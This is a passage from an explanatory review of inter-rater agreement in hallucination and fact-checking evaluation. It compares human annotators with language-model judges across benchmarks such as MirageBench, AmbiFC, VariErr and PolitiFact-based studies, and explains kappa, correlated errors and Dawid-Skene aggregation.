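One possible cause is that the organisers used a language model to plant errors in 75% of the claims. Suppose a reference reports that drug A reduced pain, and the model changes "drug A" to "drug B" in the claim. An expert who recognises the swap may call the claim a contradiction, while one who only asks what the reference establishes about drug B may call it unverifiable.

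The inconsistency affected the competition's scores. Language models that received the definitions in a prompt often answered "unverifiable" when information was missing, as the definitions required, and lost points if the experts had chosen "contradiction". GPT-4o scored 0.43 and DeepSeek-R1 0.49 on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises missed cases and false alarms. The winning system, which combined smaller models trained on the experts' labels, scored 0.60. Schopf and colleagues suggest training let these models learn the experts' habits, including some the definitions didn't describe.

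### When raters have a reference answer

Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators not to mark a detail as false just because the reference answer omits it. Annotators compared each quiz answer with the reference and could then search the web for any specific detail that the reference did not settle. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, the capital of France" passes, while "Paris, founded in 1887" fails because the date is wrong. "I am not sure" also passes, because it makes no false claim.

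Two annotators independently labelled 300 answers and agreed on 271 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). Agreement was higher than in FEVER or AVeriTeC, but the annotators had only two labels, hallucinated or not, so they never had to choose between "unverifiable" and "false".

Raters who have only two labels must either pass or fail an unverifiable claim. Under Valjakka and colleagues' procedure, an added detail fails only if the annotator finds it to be false, so a detail that nobody can check passes. VeriGray's annotators instead labeled an addition as fabricated if they couldn't confirm it. Two groups of annotators, each following one of these rules consistently, could therefore give the same unverifiable claim opposite labels.

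The choice of rule can change how good a hallucination detector appears to be. GPT-5-mini's labels for Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers show how large the effect could be, although the researchers did not rescore any detectors. With the faithfulness prompt, 279 labels differed from the human ones, and 266 of those were false alarms. With the factual-correctness prompt, only 116 differed. A detector that reproduced the human labels perfectly would therefore score 69% against the first set of machine labels and 87% against the second.

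The prompts also differed in length and layout, but the researchers found that this did not explain the improvement. A short prompt with the factual rule raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, while a longer, more structured version of the faithfulness prompt lowered it to 0.31.

In another test, they took answers that both annotators had passed and cut each down to its core. A human check of the cuts left 138 answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers and 32 of the shortened ones. Many of the false alarms therefore came from the added details, though some must have had another cause.

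Agreement was higher still in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic. For one of its two datasets, two annotators labelled about 14,000 answers from 17 language models to 827 questions. The annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question. Their kappa for each model's answers was between 0.94 and 0.98.

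A verified answer can help raters. For example, a model was asked in which year Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answered "1945". The year is right, but he graduated from Damascus University. A rater who searched only for the year could easily have passed the answer, whereas the verified answer makes the false assumption obvious.

Verified answers can't explain all of the high agreement, since Valjakka and colleagues' annotators also had reference answers. But those references were short, and many of the answers being graded added details the references didn't cover. Alansari and colleagues also report filtering their questions for clarity, which would have removed some of the difficult cases.

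Their annotators also followed an unusual rule about uncertainty. If a wrong answer included hesitation or an admission of not knowing, they counted it as an error rather than a hallucination. For example, "Qabbani graduated in 1950" gives the wrong year and would be a hallucination, but "perhaps 1950, but I'm not certain" would be an error.

This rule is useful for finding models that present guesses as facts, but an answer labeled as not hallucinated can still be wrong. A model could lower its hallucination rate by expressing doubt about everything. The guidelines for the competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, count any answer with a factually incorrect claim as hallucinated and mention no exception for uncertainty. In the two tasks that combined the datasets, competitors therefore trained their systems on labels with two different meanings.

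## Do language models grade claims as consistently as people?

A language model can grade claims almost exactly as a person does when the evidence is short and the definitions are clear. It agrees with people much less often when it has to trace an error through a long record or decide how false a political statement is.

Consistency can mean that a model agrees with people, that it agrees with other models, or that it grades its own claims as an outside judge would, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

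### Claims about a user

*The Personalization Mirage* reports the closest agreement between a model and a person. Its benchmark, MirageBench, measures how often chatbots invent things about their users. It has 150 fictional users, each of whom has revealed three facts. One is a software engineer in Seattle who has just been rock climbing and whose cat knocked over a coffee. Twelve models did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge, finding 143,616 claims about users in the responses and giving each one of four grades.

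| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | The climber enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step from a fact | Someone still watching anime at 4 am might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | The software engineer's home has a modern design |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | The climber wants to meet someone adventurous |

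A reasonable claim is roughly what earlier sections called an inference, and most stereotyped and fabricated claims are embellishments. The judge graded 42% of all claims as stereotyped or fabricated.

To check the judge, one person graded 400 of the claims without seeing its grades.

| Person's grade | Judge: grounded | Judge: reasonable | Judge: stereotype | Judge: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
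| Grounded | 99 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 109 |
| Reasonable | 1 | 79 | 3 | 0 | 83 |
| Stereotype | 0 | 5 | 85 | 4 | 94 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 9 | 9 | 96 | 114 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

They chose the same grade for 359 of the 400 claims (90%), a kappa of 0.863. Combining grounded with reasonable claims, and stereotyped with fabricated ones, raised kappa only to 0.900. The researchers had picked 100 claims from each of the judge's four grades, although the judge called three times as many claims fabricated as stereotyped. This equal sampling hardly affected the result. Weighting the claims by how often the judge used each grade gives kappas of about 0.86 for four grades and 0.89 for two.

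Of the 41 disagreements, 29 were between neighbouring grades and none were between grounded and fabricated. The most contested pair was stereotype and fabricated, with 13 disagreements. In one, a model had claimed that a user who knits, plays the piano and owns a rare parrot also drinks coffee in coffee houses. The judge graded the claim as a stereotype about that sort of person, while the human annotator graded it as fabricated because it had no connection to the facts. Both treated the claim as unsupported, so merging the two grades removes the disagreement.

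The distinction between a reasonable inference and an unsupported claim matters more for most purposes. If stereotype and fabricated count as one grade, 17 disagreements were over this distinction, and the judge was more lenient than the annotator in 14 of them. If the same pattern held across the whole benchmark, this annotator would have found about 46% of the claims unsupported instead of 42%.

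The task avoids many of the difficulties that made raters disagree in earlier studies. All the evidence fits in three sentences, raters don't have to search for more, and the instructions cover one awkward case. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim "the user is planning a weekend trip" still counts as fabricated, because the request is not evidence.

The study had only one annotator, so it can't show how far people agree with each other on these grades. A second annotator might have interpreted "reasonable" differently. The kappa of 0.863 shows that this judge grades much like this annotator, but not that it is as consistent as people in general. The judge could also see each user's full profile, which the annotator could not, though it was instructed to use the profile only for a separate accuracy check.

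### Errors in long records

Agreement was much lower when the evidence was longer and more technical. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied 225 records of AI agents (models that use tools over several steps) doing simulated industrial maintenance. In one record, a tool for finding anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the agent reported anomalies in its final answer.

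A language model and a human reviewer each labeled whether a record contained a hallucination. They agreed on 78.6% of the records, with a kappa of 0.456. The model flagged 36 records that reviewers had passed, and it passed 12 that they had flagged. Both also labeled the types of error, and a record could have more than one.

| Type of error | Meaning | Flagged by both | Flagged by only one | Kappa |
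|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 33 | 25 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | An agent skips or invents a required step | 78 | 43 | 0.613 |
| Factual | A statement contradicts the data | 50 | 39 | 0.595 |
| Logical | A conclusion does not follow | 4 | 23 | 0.211 |
| Referential | An agent refers to something absent from the earlier steps | 3 | 21 | 0.176 |

Three of the five error types have a higher kappa than the yes/no label, so raters don't always find it harder to agree on a more specific question. The two lowest kappas are for rare errors, and the prevalence effect lowers them. But agreement is also poor in the raw counts. Of the 27 records that either rater flagged for a logical error, both flagged only four.

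Badave and colleagues attribute the gap to the evidence needed to judge each type of error. They say local evidence is enough for scope, procedural and factual errors, but raters must follow the reasoning across steps to judge logical and referential ones. They add that two qualified reviewers could legitimately disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a faulty inference. For example, an agent that reports a leak no sensor detected may have invented a reading or drawn a bad conclusion from a real one, and the record may not show which.

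That ambiguity is plausible, but the point about local evidence conflicts with the paper's own definitions. They require a rater to know the prescribed workflow to recognise a procedural error, and each agent's role to recognise a scope error. A simpler cause, a mismatch in definitions, may have contributed to the low figure for referential errors. The paper's definition includes references to an earlier result that never occurred, while the model's prompt mentioned only entities, systems and tools that do not exist. Reviewers who followed the paper's definition were looking for a wider class of errors than the prompt described.

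Badave and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between two human reviewers. They describe the review as blind, but the files they gave reviewers contained the model's evaluation, with instructions to ignore it at first. If some reviewers looked at it early, the true agreement between reviewers and the model is even lower.

### Misleading language

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how well people agreed with each other and how well a model agreed with them on the same answers. Each of 1,200 people made one yes/no decision about whether an AI assistant's answer contained one of four kinds of misleading language. The answers came from 30 scenarios in which the assistant was giving advice or recommending a product, and ten people judged each answer for each kind. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the same answers, and the researchers compared its labels with the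 people's majority vote.

| Kind of language | Meaning | Agreement among people (alpha) | Model against majority (kappa) | Same label as majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70% |
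| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm statement | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83% |

People barely agreed with each other on any of the four. The model's higher scores don't show that it agrees with people better than they agree with each other, because alpha compares individuals, while kappa compares the model with the majority of ten people. Taking a majority cancels out many individual quirks, as averaging did for the crowd workers. To find out whether the model is better than a typical person, Liang and colleagues would have had to compare an eleventh person with the same majorities.

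The model did best on unverified claims, the category closest to a plain "unsupported" label. But 90% of only 30 answers is 27 matches, so the ranking of the categories is uncertain.

Paltering was particularly hard for people to judge because they saw only the conversation, not the private information the assistant had received. For example, an assistant promoting an investment fund might truthfully say that the fund's returns have been strong but leave out that it is very risky. Someone who doesn't know about the risk can't notice the omission.

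When at least 80% of the people agreed about an answer, the model always gave the same verdict as the majority. That is reassuring about clear cases, but Liang and colleagues don't say how many there were. In a follow-up, 300 people saw the model's verdicts and reasons, and accepted 89% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the category. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdicts probably influenced people. HalluTruthQA-4K has the same problem, because its reviewers were checking existing labels.

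### Matching PolitiFact's ratings

Researchers have often tested models on PolitiFact's scale because it comes with thousands of expert verdicts. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 models 17,856 statements by public figures. They counted "Pants on Fire" as "False", which left five grades, and then merged those into sets of three and two. They also gave the models web search results, but filtered out fact-checking sites so that the models could not read the verdict.

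| Number of grades | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 24% |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 47% |

The last column corrects for chance, much as kappa does, by showing where the model's score falls between guessing and a perfect score. That figure is nearly twice as high with two grades as with five, so the model was better at giving a rough verdict than an exact one.

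In Lim's comparison, The Washington Post gave the same rating as PolitiFact to only 64% of the statements, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Still, 40.5% is well below 64%. The Llama models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from four companies on all six PolitiFact ratings, plus a "not enough information" option. Without outside help, standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the ratings. Extra reasoning improved scores only slightly. Web search helped OpenAI's models greatly, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the models instead received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score reached 0.90.

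DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can match evidence to the right label if they have good information. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries a model received included the right one, so the model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. Web search offered a similar shortcut, because GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article for 46% of the claims. A score of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that a model can look up a fact-check, but much weaker evidence that it can check a claim itself.

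A study by Renault and colleagues, summarised in *Fact-check?* (2026), offers a better comparison with people. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts as true, false or uncertain, and xAI's chatbot Grok agreed with them 57.9% of the time. This is slightly below the 63% agreement between any two of the fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues, who used similar labels on news articles. The comparison is rough because the material differed, but it suggests that a model can come close to the level of agreement between two professionals, which isn't very high.

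### Five models, the same claims

A model's agreement with PolitiFact doesn't show whether another model would give the same rating. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the online fact-checking service Lenz, tested this with five models from different companies and 997 claims submitted by Lenz's users. The models could search the web, and they rated each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False".

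All five models gave the same rating to 37% of the claims. On 23%, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two grades apart, and on 3% the ratings included both "True" and "False". Krippendorff's alpha, weighted so that smaller disagreements counted less, was 0.77.

Agreement between pairs is a fairer measure than unanimity, as it was for the three fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues. Pairs of models gave the same rating to between 49% and 76% of the claims. The average was about 63%, the same as for those fact-checkers. If all disagreements count equally, the published figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.47, in the same range as the studies of human fact-checkers. So these models were about as consistent with each other as professionals are, although the two groups rated different claims.

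Like the professionals, the models disagreed most in the middle of the scale. The vote was unanimous about half the time when a majority chose "True" or "False", but between 5% and 11% of the time when a majority chose one of the three middle grades.

Some of this disagreement comes from different thresholds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims "True" and 7% "Mostly True", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated 32% "True" and 28% "Mostly True". They agreed on 49% of the claims, the lowest rate of any pair. The two models may often have assessed a claim similarly but differed on how small a flaw was enough to rule out "True".

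The scale also had no grade for a claim that the evidence can't settle. Lenz left it out because some models declined to answer far more readily than others. So a model that found no evidence either way had to pick a truth rating, and two models could easily pick different ones.

The models could record their doubts in a confidence score from 1 to 10, but they gave 9 or 10 to 76% of their answers. They also agreed less on confidence (alpha 0.44) than on verdicts, so a 9 from a single model is not very informative. The lowest score any model gave a claim was more useful. Verdicts were at least two grades apart on 54% of the claims where at least one model gave 6 or less, but on only 3% of those where every model gave at least 9.

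Lenz, a fact-checking service, may benefit from the finding that ordinary chatbots disagree, and it chose the headline measure that makes the disagreement look largest. It has published the verdicts on every claim, so other researchers can check the counts. But nobody has labelled the claims independently, so the study can't show which model was right.

Models can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reason for it. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), three models judged most of ten recent false scientific claims incorrect. But on the study's main set of claims, pairs of these models agreed only moderately about which fallacy a claim contained.

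### Why agreement can come from shared errors

Lenz's researchers argue that disagreement between models sets a minimum for the error rate. If each claim has only one correct rating, at least one of the five models was wrong on 63% of the claims. The error rate could be higher, because models often make the same mistakes and so can agree on a wrong rating.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote scored lower because the models that were wrong often chose the same answer.

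The problem extends beyond law, and it may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common. Some of the overlap arises because models are related. Two Llama models, one apparently an extension of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

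Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and models that search the web may find the same pages. If a widely copied article has the wrong date, several models can repeat the error. Human fact-checkers can share sources too, so agreement within either group doesn't prove accuracy.

To measure shared errors, researchers need to know the correct answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a statistic called *error consistency*. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two judges. If their errors were independent, the share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong would be

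c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is kappa applied to whether each judge was right instead of to which grade it chose. Suppose two judges each grade 90 of 100 claims correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 81 claims and both wrong on one, so c_exp, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. If they agree only that often, error consistency is 0. If they are wrong about the same ten claims, it is 1. Someone who measured only agreement would think the judges were far more reliable in the second case, but each is as accurate as in the first, and neither would ever catch the other's mistakes.

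*Fact-check?* warns that shared errors would make agreement between two models overstate how often either is right. It used a model from Perplexity to check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Excluding claims the Perplexity model rated mixed or could not resolve, that model confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Grok's agreement with professional fact-checkers was much lower, at 57.9%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the two comparisons used different posts and categories.

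### Can a model grade its own claims?

If a chatbot could grade its own claims reliably, it could remove the unsupported ones before anyone saw them. MirageBench tested this by having each of the 12 models list the claims in its own responses and sort them into the same four grades. The researchers then compared the share of its claims that each model graded as stereotyped or fabricated with the share that the judge graded that way.

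The models that graded the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to have the most unsupported claims according to the judge. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, put 13% of its own claims in the two unsupported grades, while the judge put 49% there. Kimi K2.5 put 58% of its own claims in those grades, and the judge put 43% there. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-graded and judged rates was −0.60, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites.

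Twelve models are too few to be sure of this. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no relationship at all. Much of the correlation also depends on two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, which reported low rates but had high judged rates. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.33. A single model did all the judging, and it belongs to the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it graded.

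It is safer not to compare self-reported rates between models. *The Personalization Mirage* suggests that some models are stricter than others about what counts as "reasonable", so a strict model will report more problems than a lenient one even when their responses are equally good. The models also divided their responses into claims differently. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response, while the judge listed 12, and listing more minor claims can change the percentage that are unsupported.

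Within a single model, strictness matters less because it affects all the responses similarly. For each model, the researchers split the responses into a better and a worse half according to the judge. They then calculated how often the model's self-reported rate was higher for a random response from the worse half than for one from the better half. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 58% for Qwen3-8B to 83% for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the 12 models reached at least 75%.

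A developer could therefore use self-grading to decide which of a model's responses to check first, but not to decide which of two models invents less. The test also does not show that a model can identify the individual claims it made up, because the model and the judge worked from different lists of claims, so the researchers could compare their verdicts only on whole responses.

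## Is disagreement a mistake or a real ambiguity?

Some disagreement between raters is error and some comes from real ambiguity, and kappa counts both as a mismatch. When one group of annotators reviewed labels they had chosen at least a month earlier, they no longer agreed with 11% of them. But many conflicts remained, because annotators on both sides still thought they were right.

One position is that each claim has one correct grade, and researchers should remove disagreement as noise. The other is that competent readers draw different conclusions from the same text, and a single label loses that information. Suppose half of a group of raters call the claim about the golfer's six Masters titles an inference, and half call it an embellishment. A researcher who takes the first position would try to find out which half is wrong. One who takes the second would record that half of the raters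 didn't accept the step from green jackets to titles.

### A debate about inference

Computer scientists had this argument two decades ago, when they began testing whether programs could tell if one short text supports another. In formal logic, a text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible situation where the text is true. The organisers of the tests used a looser definition, which required only that a typical reader of the text would infer that the statement is most likely true.

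Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recount the debate in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued for a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge a reader could use and separate what a text entails from what it only suggests. For example, "some students came" suggests that not all of them did, but the writer could add "in fact, all came" without contradiction.

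Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including those a text suggests. In a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning described the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires.

Strict rules give raters a better chance of agreeing, but the resulting labels may not match what ordinary readers would conclude. Manning's approach stays close to what ordinary readers would conclude, but it gives each claim a single correct label only if those readers mostly agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski say most researchers have since followed Manning, without any formal consensus. Their study tested whether readers do agree.

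### One cluster of answers or two?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers assumed the first sentence was true and used a slider to rate how likely the second was, from definitely false to definitely true. The researchers removed unreliable workers and rescaled each person's scores, so that different habits with the slider would not look like disagreement. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

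If disagreement is only noise, the scores for a pair should form one cluster around the right answer. The researchers fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten judgements they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the flexible model had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one pair, readers disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the disagreement is consistent with noise for most pairs and with real ambiguity for a substantial minority.

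The workers had only light instructions and a few examples, in keeping with Manning's approach, so the study can't show whether trained raters with strict rules would split the same way. A supporter of strict definitions could argue that the two clusters followed different rules because they had no shared rule to follow.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether readers also disagree because a single sentence leaves too much open, and found that more context increased the spread of answers. They showed other workers either two words, two sentences that differed only in those words, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, workers who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not imply the other. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one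 group thought that boating ruled out picnicking and a smaller group thought it left the question open.

Fatigue from longer texts could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should scatter answers at random, and the evidence for separate clusters also grew from words to sentences. It didn't grow from sentences to paragraphs, but the added context at least didn't remove the split.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

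In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

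| Labels counted | Different labels per pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own authors still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If all the disagreement had been error, the middle column should have fallen to about 1 after the annotators corrected themselves. Instead, about two-thirds of the excess over 1 remained. These pairs came from a collection chosen because of earlier disagreement, so the result is weak evidence of how common real ambiguity is in ordinary text.

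Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, but that count seems to include every pair with a withdrawn explanation. They define a label as an error only if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. By that definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors.

Even this definition doesn't cleanly separate mistakes from real ambiguity. One text said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and four annotators had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum. One chose entailment, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for it. The fourth chose contradiction, and two of the other three annotators found the explanation convincing. The study still counts "contradiction" as an error because the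 annotator who chose it later withdrew it.

### Ambiguity in fact-checking data

The same problem arises when raters check claims against evidence. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes/no questions from a search engine into about 10,900 claims. Crowd workers then judged whether sections of a Wikipedia article supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.36, even though workers judging the same section saw the same text. In 83% of the conflicts the paper lists, one worker thought the section supported or refuted the claim and another thought it did neither. In the rest, one worker chose "supported" and another chose "refuted".

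Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement in the dataset now known as AmbiFC. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 pieces of work and found that workers had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them, not counting cases where the researchers had a different opinion. Some of the claims were incomplete. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" doesn't name a country, and it is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. For 15% of all the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it.

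Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for mistakes and ambiguity in 14 existing benchmarks for fact-checking systems. They sampled 1,749 statements, each with a document and a label for whether the document supported it. Four language models checked every statement. Two of the researchers then examined by hand the 344 statements for which a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three further automatic checks.

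The researchers initially agreed with each other on only 52.4% of these cases, and they reviewed about half of the cases again. In the end, they judged 117 statements mislabelled (6.7% of the sample) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). The model was wrong in the other 68 cases. One ambiguous case depended on knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" both refer to the football club Manchester United, much as the golf example depends on knowing about the green jacket.

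Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks. They had already discarded about 42% of the statements because a language model classified them as ambiguous or unverifiable. The sample could still contain errors that the models share, because nobody checked the statements where all four models' answers matched the label.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements changed the ranking of fact-checking models. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the five models that ranked highest before these changes.

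| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth. It had matched the original labels on ambiguous statements more often than the larger models did, and it lost that advantage when the researchers removed those statements.

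The way the researchers found bad labels may also have favoured the larger models. A label could change only if a large model's answer had differed from it, so the corrections moved the labels towards large models' answers. Seo and colleagues excluded the four checking models from the ranking, but they kept o1, which comes from OpenAI, as does the checker o3-mini. Scores in the last column are very low (random guessing would score about 50) partly because a statement could enter that group only if a strong model's answer had differed from its label.

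### Clearer rules and more evidence

Whether disagreement can be removed depends on its cause. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sort the causes into uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators. Better guidelines should fill the gaps and training should improve how annotators behave, but neither will necessarily settle whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics, one of their examples of uncertain meaning.

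There is little direct evidence on how much tighter definitions help human raters. VeriGray provides a decision tree but reports no figure for independent agreement, and the SciHal experts were inconsistent even with a decision tree. A clean test would give one group of raters the old definitions and another group the new ones, then compare how well the raters within each group agree on the same claims.

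Giving all raters the same evidence prevents disagreement caused by some searching more thoroughly than others. But kappa was still only 0.36 in AmbiFC, and extra context made Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters disagree more. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues found higher agreement (0.52) on the introductions of Wikipedia articles, which they attribute to relevant information being denser there. Short, relevant evidence may therefore help more than a long document.

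### Training and adjudication

Agreement among Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators rose from an alpha of 0.44 to 0.72 over several rounds of practice and discussion, which is the clearest before-and-after figure for training. But agreement among the AmbiFC workers was still low, even though they had to pass a quiz, had their first 100 tasks reviewed and received feedback throughout.

Adjudication, in which raters settle disagreements by discussion or a further rater decides, produces larger gains. In FaithBench, agreement was as low as zero before discussion and rose considerably afterwards. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) suggests why discussion might help. Its crowd workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine any situation other than the first one they thought of. The paper predicts they would reach a consensus if they could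 describe those situations to each other, but it doesn't test this.

High agreement after adjudication is not evidence that new raters would agree. In the invented table, the two raters disagreed on 13 of the 35 claims that both had called either an inference or an embellishment. If they meet and settle all 13, they will agree on all 35. But a new rater would still be working from the original definitions, so there is no reason to expect that rater to agree with them more often than they first agreed with each other.

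The two raters may also have converged because one was more senior or more stubborn. Another pair could settle the same 13 claims the other way and also reach perfect agreement. VariErr's alpha of 0.69 has a similar weakness, since dropping the labels that other annotators reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels were wrong.

Discussion can still improve a scheme if it produces a written rule, such as "count a test without a failure as a success". To check whether the rule works, researchers would have to give it to new raters with new claims and measure agreement before those raters talk to each other.

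### More raters

Adding raters makes the majority label more stable, but it doesn't make individual readers more likely to agree. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a claim an inference and 40% would call it an embellishment. The majority label would be "embellishment" about 32% of the time with a panel of five, but only about 2% of the time with a panel of 101. Two readers picked at random would agree 52% of the time, regardless of the panel's size.

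This is roughly what happened in ChaosNLI, from which VariErr took its sentences. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of about 3,000 items, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that most of the items remained divided. They also tried to find the labels that VariErr's annotators had withdrawn by looking for labels that few people had chosen. This worked better with the choices of the four trained annotators than with those of the 100 crowd workers. The comparison is biased towards the trained annotators, because they also decided what counted as an error.

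### Statistical models of rater error

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers.

1. For each claim, take the share of raters who chose each grade as a first estimate of the probability that the grade is correct.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how common each grade is, and how often each rater gives grade k when the correct grade is j.
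3. Use the raters' estimated error rates to recalculate the probability of each grade for each claim.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let p(j) be the share of claims whose correct grade is j, and let eᵣ(j, k) be the probability that rater r gives grade k when j is correct. If rater r gave this claim grade kᵣ, then

P(correct grade is j) ∝ p(j) × e₁(j, k₁) × e₂(j, k₂) × …

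Suppose raters A and B call a claim an embellishment and rater C calls it an inference, and both grades are equally common. A and B recognise 90% of embellishments but also mislabel 40% of inferences as embellishments. C is right 95% of the time on both. The score for "inference" is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076, and the score for "embellishment" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.020. The method therefore gives "inference" a probability of 79%, although two of the three raters chose "embellishment".

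This method is useful if some raters are careless or have a consistent bias. But it assumes that each claim has one correct grade and that raters make errors independently, so it can't detect that a claim is ambiguous. Suppose two grades are equally common, and 100 raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 80% on both grades, split 60 to 40 on a claim. The method treats the 40 minority grades as independent errors and puts the odds that the majority is right at 4²⁰ to 1, or more than a trillion to one.

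Thorne, Glockner and colleagues used a related model called MACE to resolve the conflicts in the first version of AmbiFC, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertain labels. The final labels alone don't show that kappa had been 0.36. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a more flexible approach that separates item difficulty from lasting differences between annotators. It uses VariErr as its example because the same people judged the same items twice, which is true of few datasets.

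### Keeping the full spread of labels

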